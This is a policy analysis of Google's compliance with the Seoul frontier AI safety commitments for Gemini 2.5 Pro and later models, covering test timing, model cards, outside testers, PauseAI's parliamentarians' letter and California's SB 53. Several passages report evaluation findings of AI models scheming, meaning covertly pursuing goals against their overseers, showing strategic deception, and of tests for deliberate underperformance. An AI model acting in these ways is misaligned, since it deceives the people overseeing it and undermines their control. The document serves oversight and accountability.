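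Google's framework does not require this extra round to come before the release. If it came afterwards, Google released the model to the public without knowing that it had passed the alert threshold. The buffer is meant partly to limit the harm from such a mistake, but the delay would also have held up the response plan while the model was already in use.

Google has since added lower thresholds that trigger assessment and mitigation before a risk reaches a critical capability level, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version of the framework.

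### Whether late publication means late testing

In April 2025 Google's critics had none of the later documents, and inferred when Google had run its tests from when it published its reports. Kahn and Nolan reported that Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser, thought Google either hadn't finished testing by mid-April or had a new policy of withholding the results until all its users had the model.

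Perhaps nobody at Google had planned to write a model card by 25 March, since Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, had said that experimental models did not get them. This is more plausible than a strict policy of keeping results back, which doesn't fit the later dates. If Google was waiting until all users had the model, it should have published the results before Bankston wrote, because all users of the Gemini app had had access since 29 March. If it was waiting for general availability, it published them seven weeks early.

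The 22-day wait for the first card is weak evidence of when Google ran its tests, because under Doshi's rule Google would not have published a card on release day even if it had finished every test a month before.

The further 12 days Google took to publish the dangerous-capability results are better evidence that it hadn't finished testing. By 16 April it was no longer withholding documents on principle, since it published a model card that day. But it left these results out and promised a report on them soon, which unfinished tests would explain.

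But writing and approval also take time. Google's staff checked samples of the model's attempts, partly by hand, for faulty set-ups and signs of cheating. Someone also has to check that a public report on weapons tests doesn't help anyone build a weapon, and Shah said in the interview that much of the information in this area is hazardous. He also described Google, as praise, as "paranoid" about anything it says it is doing, and that caution probably slows publication.

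The length of the tests is not much of a guide to whether Google finished them before release. For the June results on machine-learning research, Google ran the model 64 times for 45 minutes and 24 times for two hours on each of five challenges. Run one after another, these would take 20 days, but Google has the hardware to do many at once and could finish in a small fraction of that time. The work of the specialists who judged the model's answers about biological and nuclear weapons would be harder to speed up.

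Google had also been late in testing its Gemini 1.0 models for dangerous capabilities. It released them in December 2023 and ran the tests in January 2024. Google did not yet have a framework and had not signed the Seoul commitments, so it broke neither, but the delay shows that it did not always require these tests before release.

In the online discussion of the parliamentarians' letter, one of its defenders said the month's delay mattered mainly because it indicated that Google had not tested the model thoroughly before releasing it. This is the right emphasis, since Google promised to assess models before deployment. But the delay only makes late testing more likely and does not prove it. The sentence about Gemini 2.0 and the change of wording between the cards are stronger evidence, though the critics could not have seen either when they first made the argument in April.

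### Whether testing at intervals keeps the promise

If Google ran the framework tests after 25 March and relied on Gemini 2.0 until then, whether it broke paragraph I depends on what it means to assess the risks of "that model" before deploying it.

The wording gives Google some leeway. Companies promised to assess risks, and their assessments should consider evaluation results "as appropriate". An assessment can therefore go beyond tests to include reasoning from an earlier model. Similarly, a building inspector who approves the tenth house on an estate partly because the first nine passed a load test has still assessed the tenth.

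The inspector would still have to check that the builder hadn't added two storeys to the tenth house. Similarly, a company that relies on old results has to judge before each release whether the new model is similar enough for them to apply. If it does so carefully, testing at intervals can satisfy paragraph I. But if it releases a model simply because the next round of tests isn't due, it has assessed the previous model and not "that model".

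Google almost certainly did some assessment of Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it. Google said within eight days that it had run development and assurance evaluations before the release, and no evidence has emerged to contradict this. PauseAI records Google's statement about internal testing in its timeline and does not dispute it.

It is less clear when Google assessed the most severe risks. It tested the model for them before 28 April, but the documents don't show whether it did so before or after the release. The later wording makes it somewhat more likely that Google did not have the full results on 25 March. If so, its compliance depends on whether someone at Google had considered, before the launch, if the Gemini 2.0 results could still be trusted for a much improved model. Google has not published any such judgement, beyond its statement six weeks later that the old results had given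 it confidence.

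## Which outsiders tested the model and when Google said so

Google has never said when it ran its own dangerous-capability tests. An outside tester with early access could have helped show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was checked before its release on 25 March 2025. But Google named no outside testers until 29 August, 157 days later, when it admitted that the UK AI Security Institute had received the model only after the release.

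### What Google disclosed from April to August

Within days of the launch, Nolan and Kahn asked Google whether it had submitted the model to the British institute or to its counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute. The question was natural because Google had given the British institute earlier generations of Gemini. In a statement on 2 April, the spokesperson described internal tests but did not answer the question.

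PauseAI points out that Google didn't mention outside testing in the first model card. In the expanded card of 28 April, Google referred to "third party external testers" without naming them. In the 9 May edition, the phrase appears only twice, both times in the section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google wrote that it tests for these risks internally and through outsiders, and that it would "report solely on internal evaluations". Both sentences describe what Google generally does, so they don't strictly establish that any outsider had tested this model.

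The gap mattered most for chemical weapons, because Google had left the open-ended questions to outside testers and then omitted their findings from the model card. The card showed how the model did on multiple-choice chemistry questions, but not what an expert could get it to explain.

Google described the outside tests in its June technical report but still did not name the testers. Google named testers in August, when a spokesperson told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute and a "diverse group of external experts". The group, which may have had other members, included Dreadnode, Vaultis and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

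### What the outside groups did

According to the technical report, the groups came from "civil society and commercial organizations", and Google paid them. They chose their own methods and wrote their own reports. Google's experts then rated the severity of the groups' findings and noted whether any crossed a critical capability level.

The groups had "black-box" access, meaning they could prompt the model but not examine its inner workings. They used AI Studio, which is open to any developer, and could turn the safety filters down or off, as any user of the site can. This access was hardly privileged, but it made the test realistic, since an attacker would have much the same.

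To test the model on chemical and biological weapons, specialists in fields such as biology, chemistry and logistics played malicious actors. They received a mission with limits on time and resources, and tried to get enough information from the model to plan it. The plan was then graded for scientific and logistical feasibility. The model often gave accurate information, but the steps were too broad to help such an actor. Another group found the model's answers on radiological and nuclear topics accurate but not detailed enough to act on, though it did not measure how much the model would add to what an attacker could already do.

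The cybersecurity testers built simulated company networks with realistic flaws and found the model much more capable than Gemini 1.5 Pro. Others studied radicalisation and harm to democracy, for which Google had no equivalent tests. Google passed those findings to its staff but didn't publish them. For the other areas, it published the testers' conclusions without scores.

### When the testers got the model

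| Outsider | What Google has said | Likely date of access |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Received the model after 25 March | Unknown beyond that |
| Apollo Research | Received the model | Late April or later |
| Dreadnode and Vaultis | Received the model | Probably May or June, if they were among the groups in the technical report |
| US AI Safety Institute | Nothing | No evidence that it had access |

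One defender of the parliamentarians' letter argued online that if Google had not given the British institute early access, it was "a fairly safe bet" that no other outsider had it. This inference is weak by itself, because private testers could easily have had access first. A company can quickly put a paid contractor under a confidentiality agreement, while an arrangement with a government may take longer.

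The technical report provides better evidence. Google wrote in it that the outside groups focused on the second preview, released on 6 May, and had access to it for "a number of weeks". They are unlikely to have had that version before 25 March, because Google would have had to hold it back for six weeks, and it released the update ahead of plan. The report came out six weeks after 6 May, so the groups may have done all their work on a model that was already public.

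This doesn't completely rule out earlier tests. The word "focused" allows for some work on other versions, and Google had mentioned outside testers in the card eight days before the second preview came out. But Google has never claimed that an outsider tested the March version before its release, although that would have been an obvious answer to its critics.

There is separate evidence that Apollo Research tested the model. Apollo's *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025), published two days after the technical report, compares how often various models scheme, or covertly pursue a goal against the wishes of the people in charge. Apollo explains there that it had advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed far more than any model Apollo had seen, but notes that "this was before we tested Gemini-2.5-Pro".

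One of Apollo's transcripts from the early Claude version contains the dates 23 and 29 April 2025. Apollo makes up the dates in its scenarios but tries to make them believable to the model, so they are probably close to the real dates. Apollo therefore seems to have tested Gemini 2.5 Pro at least a month after the release.

Apollo was almost certainly the unnamed group in Google's report that tested the model for scheming. Google wrote that this group found the model "not sufficiently capable of causing catastrophic harms on rollouts where it is scheming" (a rollout is a single test run). Apollo had used exactly those words about the early Claude version. Google also said the group tested the May preview, which fits the dates.

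The critics were probably right about all three private testers, but the evidence is good only for Apollo. For Dreadnode and Vaultis, the only evidence is the general statement in the technical report.

### What the two governments have said

Neither institute appears to have published anything about Gemini 2.5 Pro. The public knows about the British test only through Google, which has not disclosed the test's date or results.

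In July 2025 a parliamentarian asked the British government for its assessment of Google's compliance with the Seoul commitments for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the reply, given in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), the minister Feryal Clark wrote that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that the institute was in discussions with the major developers. She did not say whether Google had complied or whether the institute had tested the model. In the House of Lords, a peer complained that Google had released Gemini 2.5 without documents explaining how it had been tested and by whom. A minister answered with a general description of the institute's work, according to an extract in Westminster Brief.

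Another minister, Kanishka Narayan, later cited commercial and security sensitivities as the reason for this reticence. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he wrote that the government does not give "a running commentary" on which models the institute is testing or can access.

Some of the disappointment in Britain probably comes from how ministers described the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park. Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, told a UK parliamentary committee that the government had secured a "landmark agreement around pre-deployment testing". Anyone who took this literally would have expected the institute to see Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release, although Google had not promised this in the summit's statement.

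The institute also normally tests some models after release. In an October 2025 answer that appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Narayan wrote that the institute evaluates models both before and after deployment, in voluntary collaboration with the developers. It had tested over 30 models by then. Testing a model after release can still lead a company to improve its safeguards, but it can't influence the decision to release.

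### Google's August statement

On the day the letter came out, Google told TIME and Nolan that its models undergo rigorous safety checks during development, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers". It said this applied to Gemini 2.5 too.

Most readers would take this to mean that the institute had checked the model before its public release, which Google's admission to TIME contradicts. The statement may still be literally true, because Google kept developing the model until June, and the institute could have tested one version while Google worked on the next. But "development process" is a misleading description of tests on a model already available to hundreds of millions of people.

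The statement is also too broad. Gemini 2.5 is a family of models, and Google had written in the technical report that it had not done external safety testing on the smaller Flash models. The outside groups also had not tested the final, generally available version of 2.5 Pro. Unless other outsiders tested these models separately, the statement is wrong about at least part of the family.

### Whether one general explanation is enough

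Under paragraph VIII of the UK government's Seoul text, companies must explain "how, if at all," outsiders are involved in assessing the risks of their "models and systems". PauseAI says Google "explicitly violated" this by not stating whether governments were involved, even when reporters asked.

Google's best defence is that one general explanation covers all its models, and it had published one before Seoul. *Gemini* (2023), its report on the first Gemini models, describes how independent groups tested a version of Gemini Ultra over several weeks, using their own methods and prompts. In its answers to the OECD's questionnaire that April, Google (2025) similarly wrote that independent groups conduct external evaluations "where appropriate" and periodically report the results to its internal teams and governance groups. It added that it may bring in more outsiders when it needs another opinion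 on how close a model is to a critical capability level.

This defence would work if Google treated every model alike, but its practice varies. A government body tested Gemini 1.5, while no outsider had tested the Flash models by June 2025. A general description of Google's practice therefore doesn't show whether outsiders tested a particular model, which leaves the "if at all" part unanswered. The stricter reading, which requires Google to give an answer for each model, seems better.

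Google could also point out that paragraph VIII, unlike paragraph VII, doesn't call for "public transparency". The heading above both paragraphs calls for companies to be "appropriately transparent to external actors, including governments", so Google might have kept its promise by explaining its arrangements privately to the British government. This reading seems strained, because the government would already know whether its own institute had tested a model, and the explanation is useful mainly to everyone else.

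Refusing to answer a reporter doesn't in itself break the commitment, because Google could have put the explanation in a model card instead, but it didn't do that either. By June it had explained the role of private groups in some detail, and paragraph VIII arguably requires a company to disclose only what kinds of outsiders take part, not their names. However, Google still hadn't said whether any government was involved, and governments are the first example in the clause. A reader of the technical report would probably have concluded that no government was involved.

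Confidentiality might explain part of this, since the British government has a policy of not discussing access. If a government asks a company to keep its tests secret, the company can't fully keep its promise under paragraph VIII. But Google had told the OECD about "a government body" without naming it, and could have used the same phrase here. If the institute did not yet have the model on 2 April, Google could have answered "not yet", which the words "if at all" in paragraph VIII allow.

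The charge holds on the stricter reading, mainly for the months when Google said nothing about government involvement. In August, Google largely answered the question about Britain's involvement in a reply to a magazine that was about to publish the parliamentarians' accusation. Google has not said whether the US government's institute was involved.

### What "as appropriate" leaves to Google

The Seoul commitments give less support to the complaint that no outsider tested the model before its release. Under paragraph I, companies assessing risks should consider the results of internal and external evaluations "as appropriate", which largely leaves them to decide whether to seek outside tests, from whom, and when.

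The phrase still requires a company to have some sensible basis for its choice. Google gave its basis in the technical report, where it wrote that its outside testers review "the most capable Gemini models, with the largest capability jumps". Gemini 2.5 Pro met both conditions, as Google advertised on launch day. Google therefore can't easily argue that outside testing was inappropriate for this model, though it could argue that the appropriate time for it was later.

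That argument has some merit. Companies promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, so tests after the release count too, and Google said it used the outside groups to learn where it needed more safeguards. The same programme tested Gemini 2.0 Pro, so Google may also have had those outside results to consider in March. The outside groups would also have tested a preview of the model before deployment if Google were right that only general availability counts as deployment, but it seems more accurate to say that Google deployed the model on 25 March.

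Even then, Google did not clearly break paragraph I, which does not require a company to get outside test results before a release. PauseAI was right to accuse Google only of violating the paragraph's "spirit".

Anthropic's handling of Claude Opus 4 that spring shows what Google missed by waiting. Apollo Research advised against deploying an early version, and Anthropic released a later one. The later version schemed about half as often in tests where Apollo did not urge the model to pursue a goal at all costs, but its behavior did not change significantly in tests where Apollo did. Apollo doesn't claim credit for the improvement and is still unsure whether its advice was too cautious. But Anthropic had the warning while it could still change the model or hold it back, whereas Apollo tested Gemini 2.5 Pro too late for Google to do either with the March version.

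## The parliamentarians' letter and what became of its demands

PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London headquarters on 30 June 2025, even though Google had by then published its technical report. The report described what the outside testers had done but did not identify them. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* calls the event the group's biggest protest so far.

PauseAI targeted Google DeepMind partly because its London address made it convenient, but also on principle. It conceded that current models "aren't dangerous enough to cause mass destruction", but argued that if companies can ignore their promises while the risks are fairly low, nobody will be able to hold them to account once the risks are high and competition is fiercer. PauseAI's ultimate goal is a moratorium on frontier AI development until advanced systems can be made safe. Asking a company to publish its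 test results on time is a more modest demand, which politicians could support without backing a moratorium.

PauseAI made three demands at the protest, and repeated them word for word in the letter two months later. It asked Google DeepMind to:

1. define "deployment" so that a publicly accessible model counts as deployed
2. publish a specific timeline for releasing safety evaluation reports on all future models
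3. state for each release which government agencies and independent third parties are involved in testing, and exactly when they test

The demands go further than the simple request PauseAI presented, that Google "honour the promises they've already made". The Seoul text does not define deployment or set a deadline for reports, and paragraph VIII does not mention the names of testers or the dates of their work. The demands make more sense as an attempt to close the gaps that let Google dispute the charges. They are also slightly at odds with the accusation, since they ask Google to set a deadline that it has supposedly already missed.

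### Who signed

PauseAI's volunteers emailed their MPs asking them to sign a letter to Sir Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. The letter names PauseAI UK as its sender, so the parliamentarians were endorsing a campaign group's text. Nolan counted 60 signatories on 29 August, and PauseAI now lists 63.

Thirty-six of those 63 sat at Westminster: 14 MPs, 20 peers and the bishops of Oxford and Leeds. The other 27 sat in the devolved legislatures, ten each in Scotland and Northern Ireland and seven in Wales. The 63 included Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, and Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland.

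The signatories came from more than ten political parties, by PauseAI's count, but they had little power over the government. Of the 14 MPs who signed, eight were Greens or members of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, and only three belonged to Labour, the governing party.

Several signatories added statements. In the most specific, Baroness Kidron said that voluntary promises work only if they are transparent, and that the public needs to know the timeline and "the identity of those who have tested it". Browne warned of a dangerous race if leading companies treat the commitments as optional.

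### The letter and the record

The parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments and "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They complained that Google had released the model without a safety report, had then published only a "minimal" card, and had not confirmed to journalists whether government bodies took part in testing. They also reminded Hassabis of his view that artificial general intelligence might arrive within five years, and cited estimates by the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio of at least a 10% chance that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Those estimates explain the signatories' concern but are irrelevant to whether Google broke a promise.

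The letter's central facts are right, but some details are wrong or missing. According to the letter, a minimal card appeared "a month later", but Google published that card after 22 days. Within a month and three days, Google had replaced it with a much longer one containing the dangerous-capability results. The letter combines the later date with the earlier card, which makes Google look worse than either does alone.

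More seriously, the parliamentarians did not mention the expansion of 28 April or the technical report of 17 June, so their account of Google's documents stops with the first card. PauseAI knew about the expansion. It had acknowledged on its protest page that Google later added "vague references" to external testers, and it listed the update in the background document it published with the letter. The omission matters because the parliamentarians complained that the card lacked "any substantive detail about external evaluations", although Google had supplied some of that detail ten weeks earlier, without naming the testers.

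The parliamentarians also relied too heavily on one clause. They wrote that Google had released the model "without the transparency required by paragraph VIII", but that paragraph covers only the role of outsiders. The "public transparency" they quote comes from paragraph VII, which has exceptions for risk and commercial secrets that the letter does not mention. The pledge to report publicly on each model's capabilities comes from the preamble. Citing the wrong clause also made Google's position easier to defend. By August, Google could have ignored the missing card and argued that its technical report met most of paragraph VIII.

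### The replies from the government and Google

The British government had already commented before the letter was written. On 2 July, two days after the protest, a parliamentarian asked for its assessment of Google's compliance. The minister Feryal Clark answered on 7 July that the government expected signatories to stand by their agreements. In the same answer, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, she welcomed Google's plans to publish safety cases and the attention its "recently published framework" gave to the risk of deception by AI models.

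Neither point answers the question. A framework sets out how Google intends to test its models, but the parliamentarian had asked whether it had kept its promises about one of them. The praise for safety cases was also premature. Less than four weeks later, Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, relying on what the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) calls an "internal safety case". The card usefully describes the safeguards, but it is not the safety case itself.

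A Google spokesperson replied to the letter through the press, telling Nolan on the day of publication that the company stood by its testing and reporting processes and was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. The statement did not address any of the three demands. Google does not appear to have published a formal reply since, and PauseAI's page for the letter does not record one.

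What happened to the demands therefore has to be judged from Google's later conduct and the laws that have since taken effect.

### Defining deployment

California adopted a definition of deployment a month after the letter, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The act took effect on 1 January 2026. The bill was already before the state legislature when PauseAI published the letter, so the British campaign was not responsible for it.

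Under SB 53, a developer deploys a frontier model when it makes the model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. The definition does not depend on payment, a service guarantee or what the developer calls the release stage. The only exception is access provided primarily to develop or evaluate the model.

If the law had existed when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google would have had to rely on the exception. Tulsee Doshi's explanation, that experimental releases let Google collect feedback and improve a model, would fit the exception quite well except for the word "primary". Google opened the model to every user of its consumer app within four days, and someone who asks a chatbot to plan a holiday is using it, even if Google learns something from the conversation. Google also learns from people who use its finished models, so if feedback were enough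 for the exception, hardly any release would count as a deployment.

An experimental release like the one on 25 March would therefore very probably count as a deployment under SB 53 if the model were large enough. The law covers only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and Google has not published how many it used to train Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The parliamentarians asked Google to treat a model as deployed when it is publicly accessible, whereas the definition in California's SB 53 can also cover a private release to a few customers. On 30 September 2026, Google gave Gemini 4 Argon only to a small group of trusted cybersecurity defenders (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*), and the wider release followed on 13 October. By the parliamentarians' definition, Google deployed Argon on 13 October. Under SB 53, it may have done so on 30 September, because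 defenders who use a model to protect their systems are not mainly evaluating it. Google could reply that it was still testing the model and had said it would expand access only after more tests.

Google doesn't seem to have announced its own definition in response to the letter, but it has largely stopped acting on the distinction Doshi drew. In November 2025 it released Gemini 3 Pro "in preview" and published a model card the same day. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company runs its dangerous-capability tests for the "first external deployment of a new frontier AI model" and assesses later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. A company following this rule would have found it hard to postpone the tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling the model experimental.

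### A timetable for safety reports

SB 53 also sets the deadline that the Seoul text lacks. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A model card can serve as the report. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. That is a small sum for Google, though a legal finding would embarrass the company more than a letter would.

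Under this standard, Google would have published its first Gemini 2.5 Pro model card 22 days late and the results most relevant to the law 34 days late.

The European Union's rule is less useful to the public. Google has signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must give a report on a model's most serious risks to the AI Office, the EU's regulator, by the time they place the model on the European market. The office can accept the full report up to 15 working days late if the company acts in good faith and supplies an interim report. The public gets only a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The code sets no deadline for that summary.

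Calling a model free or experimental would not necessarily avoid the European rule, since the AI Act treats a model supplied free of charge in the course of business as being on the market. A period of fifteen working days from 25 March 2025 would have ended on 15 April, a day before Google published its first card and almost two weeks before it published the dangerous-capability results. Google could still have met such a rule by sending the AI Office a private report in time, which would have given outsiders no more information.

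The table shows how Google documented its main models after Gemini 2.5 Pro. The card dates for Gemini 3 Pro and later models come from Google DeepMind's list of model cards.

| Model | Released | Card | Dangerous-capability results | Outside testers named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025, to subscribers | 1 August 2025 | In the card | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025, as a preview | 18 November 2025 | Separate report, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode, in the launch post |
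| Upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think | 12 February 2026, to subscribers | No separate entry | 19 February 2026, in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card | None in that card |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026, as a preview | 19 February 2026 | Summary in the card | None in the card |
| Gemini 3.5 Pro | Never released | None | None | None |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 to cyber defenders, 13 October more widely | 13 October 2026 | Separate report, October 2026 | The report has sections on outside testing |

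The list gives the date when Google published or last updated each card, so it can't prove that a card was on time. It dates the Gemini 2.5 Pro card 27 June 2025, for example, although there had been a card in April. There could also have been an earlier edition of the Argon card that the list doesn't show. The evidence that the Gemini 3 Pro card was on time is better, because Google's launch post referred readers to it.

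Google had begun to publish results on release day before the letter came out. The card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a model that works through several lines of reasoning in parallel, is dated 1 August, four weeks before the letter. Google reported in the card that it could not rule out that the model had reached the critical capability level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It released the model with extra safeguards, including monitoring of how people used it, and promised more study. It later concluded that the model had not reached the level.

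The parliamentarians' suggestion that Google had abandoned its commitments was already too strong by late August. But Google had also shown that it could test a model for severe risks, find a problem, add safeguards and write all this up by launch day, which makes the month's wait for Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card look more like a choice.

The Gemini 3 Pro report was better still because it explained how the model's results related to the critical level for cyberattacks, which Google had not done clearly for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The new model solved 11 of the 12 hard hacking challenges, compared with six for the 2.5 models, and so met the alert threshold. Google had expected the old challenges to become too easy and had commissioned 13 harder ones that simulate complete attacks. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of these from start to finish, which gave readers a reason to believe it was still below the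 critical level.

### The Deep Think upgrade of February 2026

Google repeated some of its earlier conduct the following February. Willison (2026) records in *Gemini 3 Deep Think* that Google released an upgraded Deep Think on 12 February to subscribers of its most expensive plan and, through the API, to selected researchers and companies. Google advertised a score of 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 45.1% for the version it had announced in November.

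The release included no safety results. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, asking whether he had missed the system card. Calvin said it "seems nuts" not to produce one after such a jump in capability. He added that companies that disclose risks attract scrutiny, so letting a company avoid scrutiny by disclosing nothing creates very bad incentives.

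According to thezvi, Google held that its framework did not strictly require tests for the Deep Think upgrade, but said it had run additional ones and would share the results soon. It published them a week later in the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card. By then it had emerged that the upgraded Deep Think was Gemini 3.1 Pro running in a special configuration, so Google had given subscribers a new model seven days before documenting it.

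Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the critics were focusing on the wrong issue. He argued that a model's abilities now depend heavily on how much computing power it can use on each question, and that anyone willing to pay could build a more capable system than Deep Think around an existing model. He therefore thought companies should test their models at high levels of spending from the start, say $1,000 for a single task. Releasing a mode like Deep Think would then add little risk that they had not already measured.

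Brown's proposal for testing is good, but it doesn't excuse the missing results. As thezvi replied, working out how to spend the money well is much of the difficulty, so a company that sells the finished system makes its abilities available to people who could not have built it. Brown's defence also assumed that Google had already tested and released the underlying model. It turned out to be a new model, so most of the argument no longer applied.

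A seven-day delay is much shorter than a 34-day one, and fewer people had access, but SB 53 had been in force for six weeks. If Gemini 3.1 Pro counts as a new frontier model or a substantially modified one, the report was apparently due on 12 February. The model was based on Gemini 3 Pro, which already had a report, so Google could argue that it was only a revision. That would be hard to argue, because its standard version scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for its predecessor.

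### Thinner and fuller reports in 2026

The Gemini 3.1 Pro card also drew complaints. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the training data, known limitations, acceptable uses and safety policies, and condenses the dangerous-capability results into one table. In thezvi's view, this was "way better than nothing" but still "rather unacceptable", because a model that might be the most capable in the world deserved more than a quick summary. He overstated the number of alert thresholds the model had reached, writing that there were several when, according to the card, it had reached only the one for cyberattacks.

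Some of the findings in the table needed more explanation. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the model's average score was 1.27, where 1 means matching the human reference solution. In one task it cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human solution. It also succeeded almost every time at three tests of situational awareness that no earlier model could solve consistently. Google still placed the model below its alert thresholds in both areas, but did not publish the thresholds. SB 53 probably requires only a summary, so a company can meet the legal deadline with a document whose conclusions outsiders cannot check.

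The 3.5 generation offers little evidence about Google's flagship models. Google's list dates the card for the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash to 19 May 2026. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that month that a major release would come in June. People expected Gemini 3.5 Pro, but it never came out, according to Mills.

Google published far more about Gemini 4 Argon. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long. Besides the usual areas, it covers jailbreaks, the risk of losing control of AI systems, and whether the model deliberately underperforms when it recognises a test. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published on the day of the wider release, introduced Google's approach to the model's safety.

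Two weeks later, on 28 October, Google announced a stronger model in *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). Google's description of the post advertises "state-of-the-art cybersecurity" capabilities. A version of Google DeepMind's list of model cards that includes an update from 5 November had no entry for Carbon. Whether that is a lapse depends on whether the public could use the model by then, because the parliamentarians wanted reports on publicly accessible models. A late report would matter most in cybersecurity, because Gemini 2.5 Pro set off an alert in that area, as did 2.5 Deep Think, 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro after it.

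Google's practice has clearly improved since April 2025, although it does not seem to have answered the letter with a timetable. Little of the improvement can be credited to the letter, because the improvement began before it, and since January 2026 Google has also had a legal reason to publish on time.

### Naming the testers

Google came closest to meeting the third demand in its launch post for Gemini 3 Pro, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, published 81 days after the letter to Hassabis. In it, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu wrote that Google had "provided early access to bodies like the UK AISI" and had obtained independent assessments from Apollo, Vaultis, Dreadnode and others. Google had taken five months to name the same four organisations for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the UK AISI received that model only after its release.

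This is an improvement, but an incomplete one. The phrases "bodies like" and "and more" leave the list open, and "early" could mean a day or three months, whereas the parliamentarians had asked for exact timelines.

Google also left the evaluators' names out of the Gemini 3 Pro report, where they would have been most useful. The report attributes every finding from outside safety tests to "third party evaluator(s)", so readers can't tell how many groups were involved in each area. One group found that the model had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Another judged that it had moderate potential for misuse in radiological and nuclear matters, on a scale from minimal to catastrophic. Readers who wanted to ask how either group reached its conclusion would have to guess which one to contact. Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis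 and Dreadnode again in a post that December, but did not match them to the results.

After Google published its safety documents for Gemini 3, thezvi complained that he could not understand why the company did not name the testing institutions. He argued that known testers could confirm the basic facts of Google's account at release and say that they had no overwhelming objection, even if their full reports took longer. An anonymous tester can't do this without revealing that it took part.

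Such confirmation is needed more because the public reads only Google's summary of work that Google commissioned. According to *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, the outside evaluators give Google all their analyses and raw data, and Google's own experts write reports internally. xAI also keeps its testers anonymous. It told the institute that it had commissioned external tests but did not say from whom.

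Panoplia Laboratories, the only outside organisation Google names in the Gemini 3 Pro report, did not test that model. It ran a randomised trial of whether AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, help novices with laboratory work in a biological threat scenario more than the internet alone does. Written tests can't address this question, because a model may explain a procedure perfectly to someone who still lacks the skill to carry it out. Google considered the preliminary results and cited the trial among its evidence that Gemini 3 Pro would not significantly help novices, but gave no figures.

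Outsiders seem to have tested Gemini 3 Pro earlier relative to its release than they did Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google wrote that they tested a "similar earlier version" of the model and that their findings informed its decision about the critical capability levels. Google still had to judge that the final version was not materially more capable than the one tested, but the outside results could at least influence the release.

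Google disclosed less about outside testing for Gemini 3.1 Pro than it had before. The model card does not mention outside testers, and it refers readers to an earlier report that covers tests of a different model. SB 53 is stricter than the Seoul text on this point. It requires a large developer to summarise, for each new model, how far outside evaluators were involved, so one general explanation is not enough. The developer does not have to name the evaluators or give dates, so even full compliance with SB 53 would fall short of what the parliamentarians wanted.

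Google disclosed more about government involvement when it introduced Gemini 4 Argon. It said it was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for examining models before release, as Mills reported. The Argon report also has separate sections on independent external testing for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

Google has still not promised to use outside testers for every model. In the April 2026 version of its framework, Google DeepMind says it involves external parties "where required or appropriate". Where no law applies, this wording leaves the company much the same discretion as "as appropriate" in the Seoul text.
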